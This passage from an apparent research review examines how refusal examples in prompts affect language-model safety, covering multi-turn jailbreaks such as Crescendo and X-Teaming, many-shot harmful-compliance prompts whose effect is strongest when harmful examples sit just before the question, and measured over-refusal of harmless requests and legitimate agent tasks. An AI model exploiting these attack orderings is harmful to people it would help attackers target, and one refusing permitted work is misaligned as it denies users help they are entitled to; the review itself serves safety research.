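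Other evidence also links reasoning to weaker safety. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, though R1 hadn't had extensive safety training. When Mou and colleagues asked models to explain their reasoning before judging whether an answer was safe, 12 of 13 made more mistakes. They suggest that harmful text generated during the reasoning biases the final judgement.

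None of this explains why refusals in the prompt should make the results worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which safety instructions worked better inside the reasoning than in the user's prompt, reportedly because the model then attends more to its own reasoning than to the prompt. Less attention to the prompt would move the effect of examples towards zero, but would not turn it into a loss of 13 points. It could also weaken the system prompt, but the system prompt alone worked well.

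Another possibility is that the example's format doesn't suit a model that has to reason before it answers. The printed refusal includes no reasoning, so it doesn't show how to get from a disguised request to a refusal. Adding a sentence or two of reasoning about the harm to the examples would test this. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, and larger reasoning models may respond differently.

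### Longer conversations and agents

Safe examples at the start of the prompt gave little protection against attacks spread over several turns. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested ten such examples against Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates, and X-Teaming, in which attacking models adapt to each reply. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench.

| Model | Crescendo, no defence | With ten examples | X-Teaming, no defence | With ten examples |
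|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.0% | 66.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8% | 41.5% | 42.0% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 44.5% | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.0% | 55.0% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

A single example placed after the question reduced all these rates to 0%, so the weak results depend on where the examples are placed and don't show that refusals can't work in a long conversation.

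Harmless earlier turns can make a model safer too. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven tool-using models up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a bank balance, before a harmful one. All seven became safer. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely 5.7% of the time when the harmful task came first, 38.8% after one ordinary task and 57.8% after 20. The safest model, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, went from 82.9% to 91.8%. Hidden states at the first token of the reply also moved across a boundary that separated safe from unsafe outcomes with over 90% accuracy, though the researchers didn't test whether this movement caused the safer behaviour.

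Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt made the agents safer at every stage. They were still safer after 20 tasks than at the start, whereas dilution of the instruction by the accumulated text would, on its own, have made them less safe. The researchers suggest that ordinary tasks activate an "agent persona", which resembles role reinforcement. If so, the requests matter more than the model's own answers. In Llama-3.3-70B, 20 real tasks raised the safe rate from 24% to 62%. The rate reached 80% when random text replaced the answers, but only 26% when it replaced the requests.

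Sun and colleagues also filled the history with refusals of harmful tool-use requests. These refusals sometimes raised safety more than ordinary tasks did, but in some cases safety dropped sharply. The agents also refused legitimate tasks and used their tools less well. In a related test, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a tool-use benchmark fell from 78% to 50% when short agreeable sentences replaced the agent's real answers, because the model began answering in plain text instead of calling tools. Short refusals contain no tool calls either, which may be one reason the agents used tools less well. An agent that copies these refusals could seem safer partly because it does less.

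### Over-refusal

Yanshu Wang and colleagues' XSTest results can't show whether examples cause over-refusal, because they combine harmless and harmful prompts, all under attack, and aren't broken down by type of example. The researchers subtract the share of unsafe answers from the share of refusals and treat a large difference as a sign of over-refusal. But 200 of the 450 prompts are harmful, so a model that refused all of those and no harmless prompts would still score 44 points.

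Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, using examples alone and no jailbreaks. The table shows how often five models failed to reject harmful XSTest prompts and how often they fully refused harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful accepted, no defence | With examples | Harmless refused, no defence | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 13.0% | 6.8% | 11.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
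| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 35.0% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 31.5% | 26.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 6.4% |

DeepSeek and Phi became safer but wrongly refused more prompts. Gemma and Mistral did worse on both measures, so the examples didn't simply make them more likely to refuse. Most of the changes amount to a handful of prompts. Counting only full refusals also understates the effect on Phi, whose rate of partial refusals on harmless prompts rose from 8.4% to 22.4%.

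Over-refusal may also lower accuracy. With the examples, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of health questions fell from 53% to 36%, while its scores on law and mathematics fell by two points or less. Health questions more often sound dangerous, so refusals may explain some of the drop.

Many benchmarks would miss such a problem. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, a written safety reminder left refusals below 1% on average across standard science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised them by 8.3 percentage points on XSTest, from a baseline of 12.2%.

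The single example that Chen, Zhang and colleagues placed after the question caused the smallest increases in refusals. XSTest refusals went from 9.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.3% to 19.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. On OKTest, a set of everyday harmless questions, Qwen's refusal rate doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

### Other languages

Chen, Wei and colleagues translated 100 harmful requests into Marathi and tested fixed safe examples against them. The attack success rate fell from 25% to 5% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 11% to 0% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 0% in Mistral-7B. But the judge was told to count an answer as harmful only if it was in English or English speakers could easily recognize it as harmful. A fluent, dangerous answer in Marathi could therefore have counted as a failed attack, and the examples might have changed the language of the answers as well as their safety.

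Work on the refusal direction gives some reason to expect examples in one language to work in another. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) finds that a direction from one language also controls refusal in others. However, models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. English refusals could thus strengthen the refusal signal for a Marathi request without helping the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which would risk both missed attacks and refusals of harmless requests.

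Refusal directions also transfer unevenly between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that only one of the 14 languages in the earlier study, Yoruba, is truly low-resource, with little text and few tools available. In its own tests, directions from languages with at least partial safety alignment transferred broadly, while those from strongly misaligned languages didn't reliably change refusal in any language. If examples behave the same way, translating the refusals into the user's language could make them less effective than leaving them in English. This is a guess, because both studies tested directions rather than examples.

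## Example content, order and safety training

In the tests with system prompts, benign examples made some models safer and others less safe. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) examined this by putting benign and harmful examples in the same prompt and varying the number of each. The assistant complies in every example, and the two kinds differ only in whether the request is harmful. The study used no refusal examples and recorded no hidden states, so it provides only indirect evidence about safe demonstrations.

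### Three hypotheses about examples of compliance

Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses about what a model learns from such a prompt.

1. Any compliance counts. The model learns that the assistant does what users ask, so only the total number of examples matters.
2. Only harmful compliance counts. The model already helps with harmless requests, so benign examples add no new information.
3. Both count, but differently. Benign examples may add to the effect of the harmful ones (amplification) or work against it (dilution).

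The study tested four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, presenting the examples as earlier turns of the conversation, with the benign ones first. The final question was one of 1,404 harmful requests from HarmBench and two other safety benchmarks. Each request was paired with two random draws of examples, which gave 2,808 answers per setting. A judge model decided only whether each answer was a refusal, and every other answer counted as compliance, even if it was useless.

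The researchers tested whether benign examples of compliance count as much as harmful ones by fixing the total number of examples, at values from 4 to 128, and varying the harmful share. If only the total mattered, compliance would have stayed flat. It generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis at every total. The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly reacted to either kind of example. The test rejected the hypothesis at four of the six totals for that model, and at none when the benign examples were harmless rewrites of harmful requests, such as building a PC instead of a bomb.

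To separate the other two hypotheses, they fixed the number of harmful examples, h, at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of benign examples, b, and fitted

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(h + 1) + β₂ log(b + 1)

If only harmful examples affect compliance, β₂ should be zero. A positive β₂ means amplification and a negative one means dilution. The table's last column converts β₂ into the factor by which 31 benign examples multiply the odds of compliance.

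| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Effect of 31 benign examples on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

For Llama, going from 0 to 31 benign examples raises log(b + 1) from 0 to log 32, or 3.47. Multiplying this by −0.178 gives −0.62, so the odds of compliance are multiplied by e^(−0.62), or 0.54. If the harmful examples alone had produced 50% compliance, or odds of 1, the odds would fall to 0.54 and compliance to 35%. Another 32 benign examples would multiply the odds by only 0.88, because the formula uses log(b + 1), which grows more slowly as b increases.

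The increase in GPT-OSS-20B is too small to matter much. A 12% increase in the odds would raise a 10% compliance rate to 11%, and the result is statistically significant mainly because the regression uses about 42,000 answers. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest model and one of the two largest have the largest coefficients.

Dai and Patel suggest that benign examples cue Llama and Gemma to act as a helpful and harmless assistant, which also refuses harmful requests. With 48 benign and 16 harmful examples, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. If the benign examples only drew attention away from the harmful ones, compliance should not fall below its level without examples. The result resembles that of Sun and colleagues, whose agents became safer after ordinary tasks. The study doesn't show whether the effect depends on the helpful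 answers or would occur with any long conversation.

The trends were similar whether the benign examples came from everyday conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous, or the rewrites. Still, *SG-Bench* found the opposite, so the benefit may not extend to other models or attacks.

This is good evidence that models can respond to the combination of request and answer, not just to whether the assistant complied. It also confirms that benign demonstrations are a poor neutral control, because they lower harmful compliance in some models. However, the coefficients don't apply to refusals, because refusing a harmful request directly contradicts the harmful examples and could have a much larger effect than a benign example. The study also tested only harmful requests, so it provides no evidence about over-refusal.

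### The examples nearest the question

Dai and Patel also rearranged 64 examples, half of them harmful. Compliance was highest with the harmful examples at the end, just before the question. It was lower with the two kinds shuffled or alternating, and lowest with the harmful ones at the start or in the middle. Compliance was 35 percentage points higher with the harmful examples last than with them first in Gemma, about 19 points higher in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS-20B, order changed compliance by only one or two points.

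A few harmful examples are enough to raise compliance if they come last. When 16 of the 64 examples were harmful, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests if the harmful ones came last and 22% to 32% in the other arrangements, compared with 22.4% with no examples. When 48 were harmful, alternating harmful and benign examples led to slightly higher compliance than putting the harmful ones last (72.5% against 68.3%), but the benign examples run out halfway through the alternating order, so the last 32 examples are all harmful.

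This recency bias also occurs outside safety. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) attributes the finding to 2021 work on why in-context learning is unstable. Attention that weakens with distance could produce the bias. However, moving the harmful examples away from the question also moves benign ones next to it, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The usual in-context defence therefore places the developer's refusals poorly, because an attacker can put harmful examples between them and the question. This fits the finding by Chen, Zhang and colleagues that a refusal placed after the question protected the model much better.

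Chen, Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation for that result. They argue that examples in a prompt act like small steps of fine-tuning, so each harmful example moves the hidden state of the question x a little way towards compliance, and a refusal moves it back:

total shift at x ≈ shift from harmful examples + shift from the refusal

They attribute the strong effect of a single refusal to safety training, which teaches models to answer many different harmful requests with a narrow range of refusals. On their account, one clear refusal therefore produces a large, concentrated correction.

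The equation can't be right as written for a refusal that comes after the question. Attention heads read only earlier tokens, so the refusal can't change the question's hidden states. It can change only later states, including the one from which the reply begins. A plain sum also leaves out order, which Dai and Patel found matters a great deal. Recency is a simpler explanation for why the last position works so well, although fine-tuning-like updates that give recent examples more weight would fit too.

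### Training stages

Most developers release only the finished model, but OLMo's developers also publish versions from earlier stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two answers. A final stage uses reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that software can check.

Dai and Patel repeated the regression on OLMo-3.1-32B after each training stage. β₂ was +0.092 after supervised fine-tuning, −0.011 after preference optimisation and −0.012 in the finished model. Only the first value is distinguishable from zero. At that stage, 31 benign examples multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4, so examples of ordinary helpfulness made the model more likely to help with harmful requests, an effect no longer detectable after preference optimisation.

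Preference optimisation is the likely cause of the lost spillover, but the stages also use different data, and the evidence comes from one model family. Losing the spillover also doesn't make a model safer in every respect. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured unsafe answers to plain harmful requests in twelve versions of the smaller OLMo 3 7B. On the SORRY-Bench test, the rate was 39.0% before any of these stages and 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning in the branch without extended reasoning. Preference optimisation then raised the rate, and the finished model had a rate of 3.9%.

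Some evidence from model internals is consistent with the regression. Labunets compared training stages in a much smaller OLMo model and found that removing the refusal direction had no useful effect before supervised fine-tuning. Removing it suppressed refusals after that stage, and more strongly after preference optimisation, although the direction stayed nearly the same. Preference optimisation may therefore make refusal depend more on an existing direction, which might make refusal less affected by benign examples. This is speculative, because no single model has undergone both tests.

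### Copying the wording without the decision

A model can copy the wording of the example answers without copying what they do. To measure this, Dai and Patel started every example answer with the same words, either "Answer:" or "Sure I can help with that!", and checked how often the model's own answers began that way.

Given 32 benign and 32 harmful examples, Llama began 86.9% of its refusals with "Answer:" when the examples did. It also began 51.5% of its refusals with "Sure I can help with that!" when the examples used that opening. Gemma began 52.1% of its compliant answers with "Sure I can help with that!" but only 0.1% of its refusals. GPT-OSS-20B also almost never copied the format when refusing, because it gives a standard refusal instead. OLMo was between Llama and these two models.

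In Llama, format copying and compliance varied independently. As the share of harmful examples rose from a quarter to three-quarters, the rate of copying "Answer:" stayed between 86% and 92%, while compliance went from 10.5 points below its level without examples to 17.0 points above. Dai and Patel conclude that Llama handles format and compliance separately, whereas in Gemma a refusal overrides the format copied from the examples. This is a reasonable reading of the outputs, but it doesn't identify what causes the difference inside the models.

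The cheerful opening also raised harmful compliance by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Example wording that reduces harmful compliance in one model could therefore increase it in another.

Phrase matching would also be less reliable if a model copied as readily as Llama does, because a helpful answer could begin with a copied "I'm sorry" and be counted as a refusal. A better check would be to give the example refusals an unusual but neutral opening, then count how often the model copies it when helping with harmless requests. Frequent copying in those helpful answers would show that the model had learned the format without learning to refuse everything.

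### Models without safety training

A base model has been trained only to predict text, without instruction or safety training. If refusal examples work on base models, their effect can't depend entirely on refusal behavior learned in safety training.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, gave base models a prompt called URIAL, which combines written instructions with three worked examples. One example is a long, considerate refusal to help torture a friend who stole money, and the others are harmless or nearly so. A judge model rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 with a bare question format, 4.29 with URIAL and 4.97 with eight examples instead of three. The safety-trained chat version scored 5.00. The five added examples included another one about safety. Helpfulness fell slightly with the added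 examples, from 4.22 to 4.08.

The refusal example may not contribute much to safety. Llama 2 70B scored 4.88 with only one example, about renewable energy, and instructions that allow the model to decline controversial requests. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, later separated the effects of the prompt's parts. The table gives their safety scores for base Llama 2 models, all with the same question-and-answer layout.

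| Model size | Layout only | With instructions | With examples | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.47 | 3.19 | 4.75 | 4.97 |
| 13B | 1.74 | 3.78 | 4.81 | 4.95 |
| 70B | 1.74 | 4.43 | 4.97 | 5.00 |

The three examples helped more than the instructions at every model size, and the instructions helped the largest model most. But Huang and colleagues kept or removed all three examples together, so the scores don't show how much the refusal contributed. Low-quality output can also score well on safety. Without the layout, the 7B model often repeated itself or wrote nonsense, yet its safety score was 2.12, higher than the 1.47 it got with the layout.

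Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, varied the refusals across three versions of a URIAL prompt, each with two harmless examples and three refusals. The refusals contained only a stock line such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that request", only the reasons for declining, or both. The table shows how often base models answered harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark and how often they failed to answer harmless XSTest questions fully.

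| Model | Example refusals | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests not fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stock line | 1% | 42% |
| | Reasons | 6% | 19% |
| | Both | 3% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock line | 1% | 48% |
| | Reasons | 4% | 28% |
| | Both | 4% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Stock line | 1% | 42% |
| | Reasons | 7% | 19% |
| | Both | 3% | 37% |

Leaving out the stock line greatly reduced over-refusal. When asked how to kill a Python process, a model declined if its examples contained the line and explained the command if they gave only reasons. It's less clear that the models got better at recognizing harm, which can be assessed with d′, a measure of how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. When reasons replaced the stock line, Llama's d′ barely changed on the MaliciousInstruct figures (2.5 to 2.4), so it mostly became less ready to refuse. On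 AdvBench, Llama answered 6% of harmful requests either way, and its d′ rose from about 1.8 to 2.4. The MaliciousInstruct comparison is less reliable because rates near 1% rest on very few answers.

Kim and Kim found the same advantage when they fine-tuned models on the different kinds of refusal. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to every reasons-only refusal in the safety data cut Llama's full answers to harmless XSTest questions from 71% to 44%. Repeating one fixed opening may therefore cause part of the over-refusal, whatever the words mean. Fine-tuning on 15 different refusal lines instead of a fixed one raised full answers from 39% to 55%. These results favour safe demonstrations whose refusals give reasons and don't all start alike. However, Kim and Kim had no condition without refusal examples, and their prompt also contained written safety instructions.

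Examples can have such large effects on base models partly because these models can already produce much of the required behaviour. Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, token by token. At 77.7% of positions, the chat model's token was also the base model's most likely token. The differences were largest near the start of an answer and often involved words like "However" and "sorry". *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found that fixing just the first two tokens of an answer raised a base OLMo model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 42% to 78%. Different openings also led to different patterns of refusal and compliance. Refusal examples may therefore work on base models largely by making certain openings more likely.

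Base models also have some of the internal signals involved in refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts, unlike harmless ones, move a base model's hidden states along the refusal direction of the matching chat model, even though base models don't refuse. They conclude that safety training connects an existing signal to refusal. Safe demonstrations might make the same connection temporarily. Applying the earlier removal test to a base model with refusals in its prompt would show whether they do.

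### Recent closed models and the range of the evidence

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports the most recent test on closed models. It covers nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as they stood in August 2026. The 60 test questions, which are borderline rather than dangerous, ask for a negative opinion about some class of real institutions. The refusals in the conversation are the model's own, not examples that a developer wrote.

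In one condition, the models answered a harmless factual question on the same topic before the borderline one. This lowered compliance with the borderline question in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, compliance fell from 24.7% to 0.7%. A single ordinary exchange can make even large models more cautious, as longer runs of benign examples did in Llama and Gemma.

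The effect of an earlier refusal varied more across models. When Opus 5 had just refused an extreme version of the question, it answered the milder version 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when asked directly. Three other Anthropic models also became more compliant, but compliance fell by 15.5 to 23.0 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Haiku 4.5. In every model, compliance was lower after a refusal on an unrelated topic than after a related one, so an unrelated refusal must have reduced compliance even further in those last three models.

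These results suggest that developers who demonstrate refusals of extreme requests could make some models more likely to comply with milder requests on the same topic. But compliance didn't increase on the public benchmark requests that the models had refused, which mostly asked for usable content such as instructions or code. Opus 5's compliance with these requests fell by 13.3 points. Any risk therefore probably concerns opinions more than dangerous instructions.

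The table shows which models the different kinds of test cover, including the tests of in-context defence described earlier.

| Text in the prompt | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before the question | 4 to 72 billion parameters | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| One refusal after the question | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
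| Benign and harmful examples together | 8 to 32 billion parameters | None |
| Examples for base models | 7 to 70 billion parameters | None |
| One earlier exchange before a borderline question | None | Nine models, August 2026 |

The newest models tested with developer-written refusals and clearly harmful requests are closed models from 2025. Newer models may well respond differently, since even OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, which are similar in size and age, reacted differently to the same examples. Evidence about hidden states covers even fewer models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tracked the drift that harmful examples cause only in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and outside researchers can't measure this drift in closed models.
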